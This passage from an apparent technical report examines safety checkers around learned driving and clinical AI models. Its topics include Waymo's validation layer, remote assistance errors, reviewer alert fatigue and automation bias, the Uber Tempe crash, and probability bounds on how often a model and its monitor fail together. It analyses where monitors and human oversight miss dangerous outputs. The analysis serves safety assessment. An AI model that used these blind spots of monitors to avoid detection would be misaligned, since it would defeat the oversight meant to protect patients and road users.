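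The layer's independence is hard to judge because Waymo does not explain in either article how much perception it shares with the system that plans the trajectories. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, one foundation model underlies the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. That model detects the objects around the car, generates the trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer depends on those signals, a cyclist the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check. A fixed limit on speed or braking would still apply, but a collision check cannot account for objects missing from its list.

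Waymo presents the layer as a reason to distrust pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems fall short of Waymo's "safety bar" for a fleet as large as its own. Thirumalai argues that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. But a validator made with AI can also hallucinate, so the argument depends on how much of the layer consists of hard constraints.

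The companies on the other side include Tesla, Wayve and Waabi. Axios reports that they describe their end-to-end systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. The technical argument for these systems is that any list of objects and positions discards information. A network that works from the raw images may respond to a pedestrian's glance or a driver's hesitation, which the list leaves out. A validator that uses the list could then raise a false alarm, blocking a correct manoeuvre because it lacked the data that justified it.

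The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, and passes rich learned signals between the model's parts to avoid losing such details. The difference is that Waymo's model also produces an explicit description of the scene so that other software can check it. NVIDIA combines the approaches in another way, with a pair of driving programs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

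Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, because high safety standards favour the company with the most experience. Waymo also hasn't published a comparison of its cars with and without the validation layer. Its crash record covers the driving model, sensors, maps and validation layer together, so it can't show how much the layer contributes. Waymo could answer much of this question by publishing how often the layer blocks a trajectory, and replaying those moments in simulation to see how many of the blocked trajectories would have ended in a crash.

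## Handing refused decisions to a person

Wu and colleagues only simulated the handoff to a clinician. In a real handoff, the person needs enough time to act before harm occurs and the authority to change the outcome. They also need to know what the system proposed and why the checker refused it. Enough people must be on duty to handle every case.

### A pharmacist, a driver and a remote assistant

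A methotrexate order can usually wait, so a hospital pharmacist who reviews a doubtful one can hold it, check the patient's kidney tests in the record, and telephone the doctor who wrote it. If the pharmacy is busy, orders queue up, but the delay is seldom dangerous except for urgent drugs such as antibiotics for sepsis.

A driver who takes over from an automated car has complete authority and a direct view of the road, but only a few seconds to act. A driver who has been looking elsewhere will spend most of that time working out what is happening.

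The remote assistants who support driverless cars have less authority than either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants answer questions from the cars but do not monitor or drive them, and that a car can reject the advice. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Every remote handoff needs a fallback like this because the connection can fail.

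A remote assistant can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings.

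All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A car's software can check a suggested path and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it could not settle itself. A safer rule would let one assistant keep the car stopped, but require a second assistant or the car's own sensors to confirm that the signals are off before it moves.

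The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) says most of the reported school bus incidents came after Waymo said it had completed a software fix in November 2025. It is unclear how many of these incidents involved a remote assistant.

Handing decisions to a person can also fail when too many requests arrive at once. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that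 this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

In a hypothetical case where each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. That may be enough when requests arrive at unrelated times, but if 600 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits more than four minutes. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. The power cut was a common-cause failure, and staffing based on an average day did not allow for it.

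### The arithmetic of alerts

Clinical checkers can overload reviewers even on an ordinary day. Suppose a language model produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1% of them are harmful. A checker catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get 585 alerts a day, 90 for harmful outputs and 495 for harmless ones, so about 15% of the alerts are correct. The other 10 harmful outputs pass undetected.

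If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, $c$ the checker's coverage and $q$ the share of harmless outputs it flags, then the chance that an alert is real is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{c\pi}{c\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

With the same checker and the same 10,000 outputs, this chance falls sharply as harm becomes rarer:

| Harmful outputs | Real alerts | False alerts | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful outputs missed by the checker |
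|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 925 | 49% | 50 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | about 509 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | about 500 | about 501 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Cutting a model's harmful outputs from 1% to 0.1% reduces the reviewers' work by only 13%, because most of the alerts were already false. The share of alerts that flag a real problem falls from one in six or seven to about one in 57. Keeping the original share would require the checker's false alarm rate to fall tenfold as well, from 5% to 0.5%.

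At five minutes per alert, 585 alerts take about 49 hours to review, which is a full shift for six people. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of the real alerts, they let through 18 harmful outputs, more than the 10 the checker missed.

### What override rates measure

Hospitals had this problem long before language models, because prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. To *override* a warning is to go ahead despite it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

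An override is appropriate if the alert was false or did not matter for the patient, and inappropriate if the doctor dismissed a real danger. The override rate alone cannot distinguish the two. The same review describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who acted on those four and dismissed the other 44 would have an override rate of 92% and no errors. Dismissing the same number at random would produce the same rate, but the doctor would usually miss all four alerts that mattered.

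False alerts can cause *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains.

Some doctors seem to read the alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% otherwise. Many overrides were probably reasonable, since the patient may have tolerated the drug well, although earlier tolerance does not rule out later harm.

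To count inappropriate overrides, experts have to judge individual alerts against the patient's record. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, took the first step at Erlangen University Hospital by evaluating whether an alert's content was appropriate and, separately, whether it was relevant to the patient. An alert can be pharmacologically correct but useless, for instance if the doctor has already adjusted the dose.

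### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

When a harmful output passes the checker, a clinician has to notice the error without an alert. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

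Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Older evidence suggests that experience only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product might have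 a very different error rate.

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help on balance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those averages, the advice helps if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, so for them it has to be right more than about 42% of the time. These thresholds count all errors equally, although some medical errors are more serious than others.

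The most encouraging result for human review is from a randomised trial of Google's AMIE, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. Those overseeing the model usually caught the hallucinations, and their oversight of the model led to fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists did the counting, the 6.5% may omit hallucinations they missed. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which pharmacists working with a language model detected serious harms 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone.

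Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a handoff in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

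The traffic light is in effect a validation agent that warns a person instead of blocking the output. The trial is good evidence that such a warning can help, but it tested the rating and the benchmark figure together, so the contribution of each is unknown. In addition, half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. In a clinic where one in a hundred is wrong, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

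### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the operator became the last safeguard against a collision.

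The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

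Uber's own software could brake too, but the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so it added a one-second delay called *action suppression*. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

| Time before impact | What happened |
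|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 s | The software predicted that she would be in the car's path, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown |
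| 0.02 s | The operator turned the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The slowdown was gradual because the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its own braking limits. The car could brake harder than those limits allowed. When the delay began, it was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit, but at a speed far below 39 mph.

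The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. The agency considered her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times before with the car driving itself.

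About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had dealt with false alarms by relying more on the operator, but it had also removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive and the warning that could have made her look up in time.

### What reduces the load on reviewers

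The simplest remedy is to send fewer alerts and rank the rest. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives results from a hospital with three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

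Removing the reminders would have cut alerts by 42% and lost just over 1% of the interceptions, so the reminders achieved very little. The study did not randomise the alert levels, and serious problems tend to get the higher ones, so the figures do not prove that ranking changed anyone's behaviour. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut its alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily.

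Some alerts fire because of a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital that also fired when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Fixing such a fault removes alerts without reducing safety.

The evidence for requiring people to justify an override is weaker. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors could override only by choosing a reason. They still overrode 59.6% of the alerts. Most often, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, but the recorded reasons do not show whether they did. The study also had no comparison group that could override without a reason. Free-text comments are more useful because they can show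 that a patient cannot tolerate the recommended drug or that the alert went to the wrong doctor.

Audits can check the reviewers themselves. Tesla told Markey that it randomly audits how its remote operators handle help requests and temporarily withdraws anyone with a knowledge gap for more coaching. It gave no error rates, so the effect of these audits is unknown.

Random audits are also inefficient at finding rare failures. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the checker passes 9,415, of which 10 are harmful. An auditor who examines 300 of these at random has only about a 27% chance of finding even one. Planting known errors among the cases reviewers see measures their performance better, and the trials with deliberately flawed advice did essentially this. A hospital would have to ensure that no planted error could reach a patient.

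Developers can also limit the escalation rate, the share of outputs that go to a person. Wu and colleagues consider 20–30% tolerable as long as clinical staff are available. At 10,000 outputs a day and five minutes per review, that rate would require 21 to 31 reviewers working full shifts. Llama 3.1 8B would far exceed the limit, since the rule layer withheld about 64% of its answers on the scenarios from three hospital sites.

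No experiment described here tested a limit on how many refused decisions are handed to a person. Such a limit can be harmful if designers meet it by making the checker less sensitive, because the checker then misses more of the dangerous decisions. Uber's delay had a similar effect. When requests exceed what staff can handle, reducing the service is safer, for instance by taking cars off the road or restricting a clinical model to simpler questions.

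### Whether the reviewer mainly absorbs the blame

Critics object that a human reviewer often does little for safety and mainly gives the developer someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The Tempe crash supports the objection. The NTSB put the operator's failure to monitor the road first in its statement of probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had broken a clear rule against using a phone. But research had long shown that people are bad at watching a system that seldom fails, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop paying attention.

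Defenders reply that review works when people have enough time and staff, and the cardiology trial supports them. But time alone is not enough. Flawed advice misled the physicians in the 2025 trial even though they had 75 minutes for six cases, far more than most clinics could offer. The 2026 trial suggests that reviewers also need something to direct their attention to the doubtful cases.

A developer should therefore count a reviewer as a safety layer only after measuring how many dangerous decisions reviewers catch under a normal workload. Otherwise, the objection about blame is hard to answer. Uber could have done a basic version of this check before the crash by watching the videos it already had to see whether its operators were looking at the road.

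## Estimating how often the whole system will fail

An assurance case needs an estimate of how often the whole system will cause harm. That rate depends on how the failures of the learned model and its checker relate to each other, as well as on how often each one fails. Suppose the model makes a dangerous decision in one of every 1,000 situations, and the checker misses one dangerous decision in 100. Multiplying these rates predicts an accident in one of every 100,000 situations, but this estimate can be badly wrong because it ignores how the failures are related.

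### When multiplying works

Let $M$ be the event that the model makes a dangerous decision, and $C$ the event that the checker fails to stop it. The probability of an accident is

$$P(M \text{ and } C) = P(M)\,P(C \mid M).$$

This holds for any two events. The last factor is the checker's miss rate on this model's dangerous decisions, which is one minus its coverage. Engineers often measure the miss rate on something else, such as a benchmark or a set of planted errors. Multiplying by that figure is valid only if the checker has the same miss rate on the model's own dangerous decisions.

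If each of two checkers misses 5% of dangerous decisions, the pair may miss anything from 0 to 5%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Testing each checker separately cannot show how much their errors overlap, because each checker's own miss rate is 5% regardless.

Errors can coincide even when the checkers share no code or data. Suppose one dangerous decision in ten is hard to recognise, and each checker misses 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the pair misses

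$$0.1 \times 0.41^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7%, almost seven times the figure from simple multiplication. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the excess is a covariance, which measures how far both components find the same situations difficult. Engineers typically do not know its value and cannot easily estimate it.

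### Programs that fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how large the excess can be for separately written programs. Engineers were already running pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling because they expected different programmers to make different mistakes.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

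Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Students from both universities made shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem and do not say that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby read the same experiments as evidence that the average benefit can be considerable, although nobody can say how large it is for a particular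 system.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the original ones:

| Programs | Joint failures predicted by independence | Joint failures observed |
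|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', but their failures coincided at least as strongly. The nearly identical totals suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all three languages. A team that asks two coding agents to write the same checker should therefore not multiply the two versions' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss the same error.

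### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it had no design faults.

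They call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect checker never misses a dangerous decision, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the learned model makes a dangerous decision in a randomly chosen situation, and $p_B$ the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one dangerous decision it would miss. The argument has three steps:

1. An accident requires the model to fail and the checker to miss the failure. A perfect checker misses nothing, so an accident can happen only if the checker is imperfect.
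2. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, namely that it misses every dangerous decision. The probability of an accident is then at most the probability that the model fails and the checker is imperfect.
3. A checker either has a flaw or does not, and this stays the same from one situation to the next. Once $p_A$ is known, the existence of a flaw gives no information about whether the model will fail in the present situation. The two events are therefore independent.

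It follows that

$$P(\text{accident}) \le p_A \, p_B.$$

With $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the bound is 0.00001.

*Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the independence with two urns. One contains a ball for every situation, coloured black if the model would fail in it. The other contains a ball for every checker that a comparable team could have built by the same process, coloured black if that checker falls short. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not change the chance of drawing a black ball from the other.

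The 0.01 is the probability that the checker is imperfect, not its miss rate. If engineers know that a checker misses 1% of dangerous decisions, it is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is 0.001, no better than the model alone.

The bound is also an average over two outcomes. For a fleet that meets a million situations, it means an average of at most ten accidents. But every car has the same checker design, so there is a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of up to about 1,000. A regulator may care more about the bad outcome than the average.

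### Doubts about both components

The derivation treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and evidence about one can change beliefs about the other. For example, if the model fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazards and therefore trust the checker less.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the hazards, in which case $p_A$ is 0.0005 and $p_B$ is 0.005. If they did not, the values are 0.0055 and 0.055. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is

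$$0.9(0.0005 \times 0.005) + 0.1(0.0055 \times 0.055) \approx 0.0000325,$$

more than three times the product of the averages.

To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $c_0$ for causes that would defeat both components, and assume that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

$$c_0 + (1-c_0)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates, leaving those common causes aside. They suggest 0.00001 for $c_0$, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. The result for the earlier figures is then about 0.00002 instead of 0.00001. If engineers improved both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would stay just above 0.00001. At that point, further work on the model or the checker achieves almost nothing unless it also reduces the common causes.

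Another method, which Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.0001, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The method doesn't require any assumption about how the two doubts are related, but 15% doubt is large for such a strong claim.

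Testing cannot easily establish that a checker is perfect, because a checker with a tiny failure probability would pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues found that, under their most cautious assumptions, even endless successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore propose settling for "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small value $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that the checker falls short of that standard, the bound is

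$$\varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A p_B.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and the original figures, this comes to about 0.000011, so the weaker standard costs very little.

### False interventions

A missed danger requires both the model and the checker to fail, but a checker can cause a false intervention by itself. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the two rates separately for a system that operates continuously:

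$$\begin{aligned}
\text{missed dangers per hour} &\le m_1 + f_A\,p_1,\\
\text{false interventions per hour} &\le m_2 + f_B\,p_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f_A$ is the model's rate of dangerous failures, and $p_1$ is the probability that the checker has a flaw that could make it miss one. Similarly, $p_2$ is the probability that the checker has a flaw that could cause false interventions, and $f_B$ is the rate of false interventions if it has such a flaw. The terms $m_1$ and $m_2$ cover failures in anything the model and checker share, such as sensors.

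The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the harm such an event causes. A $p_1$ of 0.001 already greatly reduces missed dangers. But if false interventions are dangerous, $p_2$ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed checker would rarely intervene.

American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, shows how dangerous a false intervention can be. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft stalled repeatedly and rolled fast. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and so as a sign that one of the aircraft's data buses had failed. The aircraft's real roll rates exceeded that limit and set off an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

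Trying to avoid false alarms can also disable a checker. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false warnings. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

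### Learned checkers and machine-checked proofs

A learned checker hardly qualifies as "possibly perfect". Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real-world application. That makes $p_B$ practically 1. A validation agent may still prevent most of the harm, but its developers have to show this by measuring its coverage, and two language models often make the same mistakes.

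A rule-based checker has the same limit if a neural network supplies its list of obstacles. If the network overlooks an obstacle in one in every 10,000 situations, and the driving model relies on the same list, a perfect braking rule will not prevent the resulting collisions.

AI systems can now write long proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI because a small program checks each step and rejects any that are invalid. Proofs about software have usually taken experts a great deal of time, so AI-written proofs could let many more teams verify their checkers, and verify them again after each change.

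A proof that the code meets its specification should reduce $p_B$, but only the part that comes from coding errors. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of imperfection at 1%, with 0.4% for coding errors and 0.6% for specification errors. A valid proof removes the 0.4%. With 0.00001 still set aside for common causes, the bound falls from about 0.00002 to 0.000016, a modest gain. The proof also doesn't cover the sensors. If the same AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can misunderstand the hazard and then correctly prove that the code enforces the wrong rule.

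### A better driver in a less safe car

Developers who cannot claim that their checker is perfect have to measure its coverage, which can change whenever they retrain the model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). One neural network handled all the driving, from perception to control of steering and speed. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects ahead with LiDAR and braked hard if the car got too close to one.

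The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then repeated the trip with the same driving decisions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This showed which crashes the monitor could prevent but excluded any that unnecessary braking might cause.

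The table compares stages 2 and 5, the two at which the network drove best by itself.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Double pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Double vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
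| Double both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor, but 18% more often with it, because the monitor missed 40% of the crashes at stage 5 and only 25% at stage 2. The network had probably learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, leaving those that were harder to stop.

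Averaged over the four traffic levels, the stage 5 car with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same since stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim to know how common it is. Their car was immature, crashing every one to three and a half kilometres without the monitor, and a real car's rare failures may follow a different pattern. They followed one network through one course of training and gave no margins of error, so the 4% difference in default traffic may be due to chance. The monitor made every version safer, but it could not have done any harm in this set-up.

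Engineers therefore have to measure the model and checker together after every change to the model. The bound for a possibly perfect checker avoids this because it already assumes that an imperfect checker misses everything. Retraining the model then changes only $p_A$ in the bound.

### Counting trials without a failure

Testing the complete system requires no assumption about how its parts interact. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each demand, the chance of $n$ independent demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$, like the one for the Woebot trial, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

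$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that $p$ is below 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

The demands must have the same mix as in real use, and someone has to recognise each failure. A clinical system with 10,000 requests a day would reach 300,000 in a month, but experts would need 25,000 hours to judge all the answers at five minutes each.

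Testing the model and checker separately takes far fewer test cases than testing the whole system, but the cases for the checker can be slow to collect. About 3,000 demands without a failure show that the model's failure rate is below 0.001, and 300 dangerous decisions, all detected, show that the checker misses less than 1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands to produce those 300 decisions. Engineers can create dangerous decisions faster in a simulator, but they then have to show that the mix matches the model's own failures.

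Cars need far more testing because fatal crashes are so rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the US rate for 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Testers would have to drive automated cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher.

Other evidence can reduce that distance. An assessor might be 90% confident before any road tests that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, for example because engineers have verified a simple safety layer. In that case, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement is 476 million. The method makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, but the shorter test is justified only if the 90% confidence is.

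A software update weakens the evidence from earlier testing. After 69 million miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million miles, which is more than the original test, because the strong prior confidence applied to the old version. The simulated car shows that an improvement in the driving model alone is not a good reason to be 99% sure.

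### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would average about 2.2 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had none, this would be weak evidence about fatal crashes, since cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have an 11% chance of the same record. The 95% upper confidence bound on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate of about 1.1. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure includes rural roads and old cars, and Waymo changed its software during those miles.

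Less serious crashes are more informative because they happen more often. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once every million miles, they will have about 200 in 200 million miles. A fleet with only 40 such crashes over the same distance is almost certainly safer in that respect. A fleet's record can therefore support claims about injuries or airbag deployments well before it can support claims about deaths.

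A failure rate for the whole system doesn't show how much of its safety comes from the validation layer. Suppose a car has an accident in one of every million situations. Its driving model might make a dangerous decision once in 1,000 situations, with a validation layer that stops 99.9% of them. Or the model might make one only once in a million, with a layer that stops none. The accident rate would be the same, but removing the layer would make accidents 1,000 times more common in the first case and have no effect in the second.

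### Probabilistic contracts across three layers

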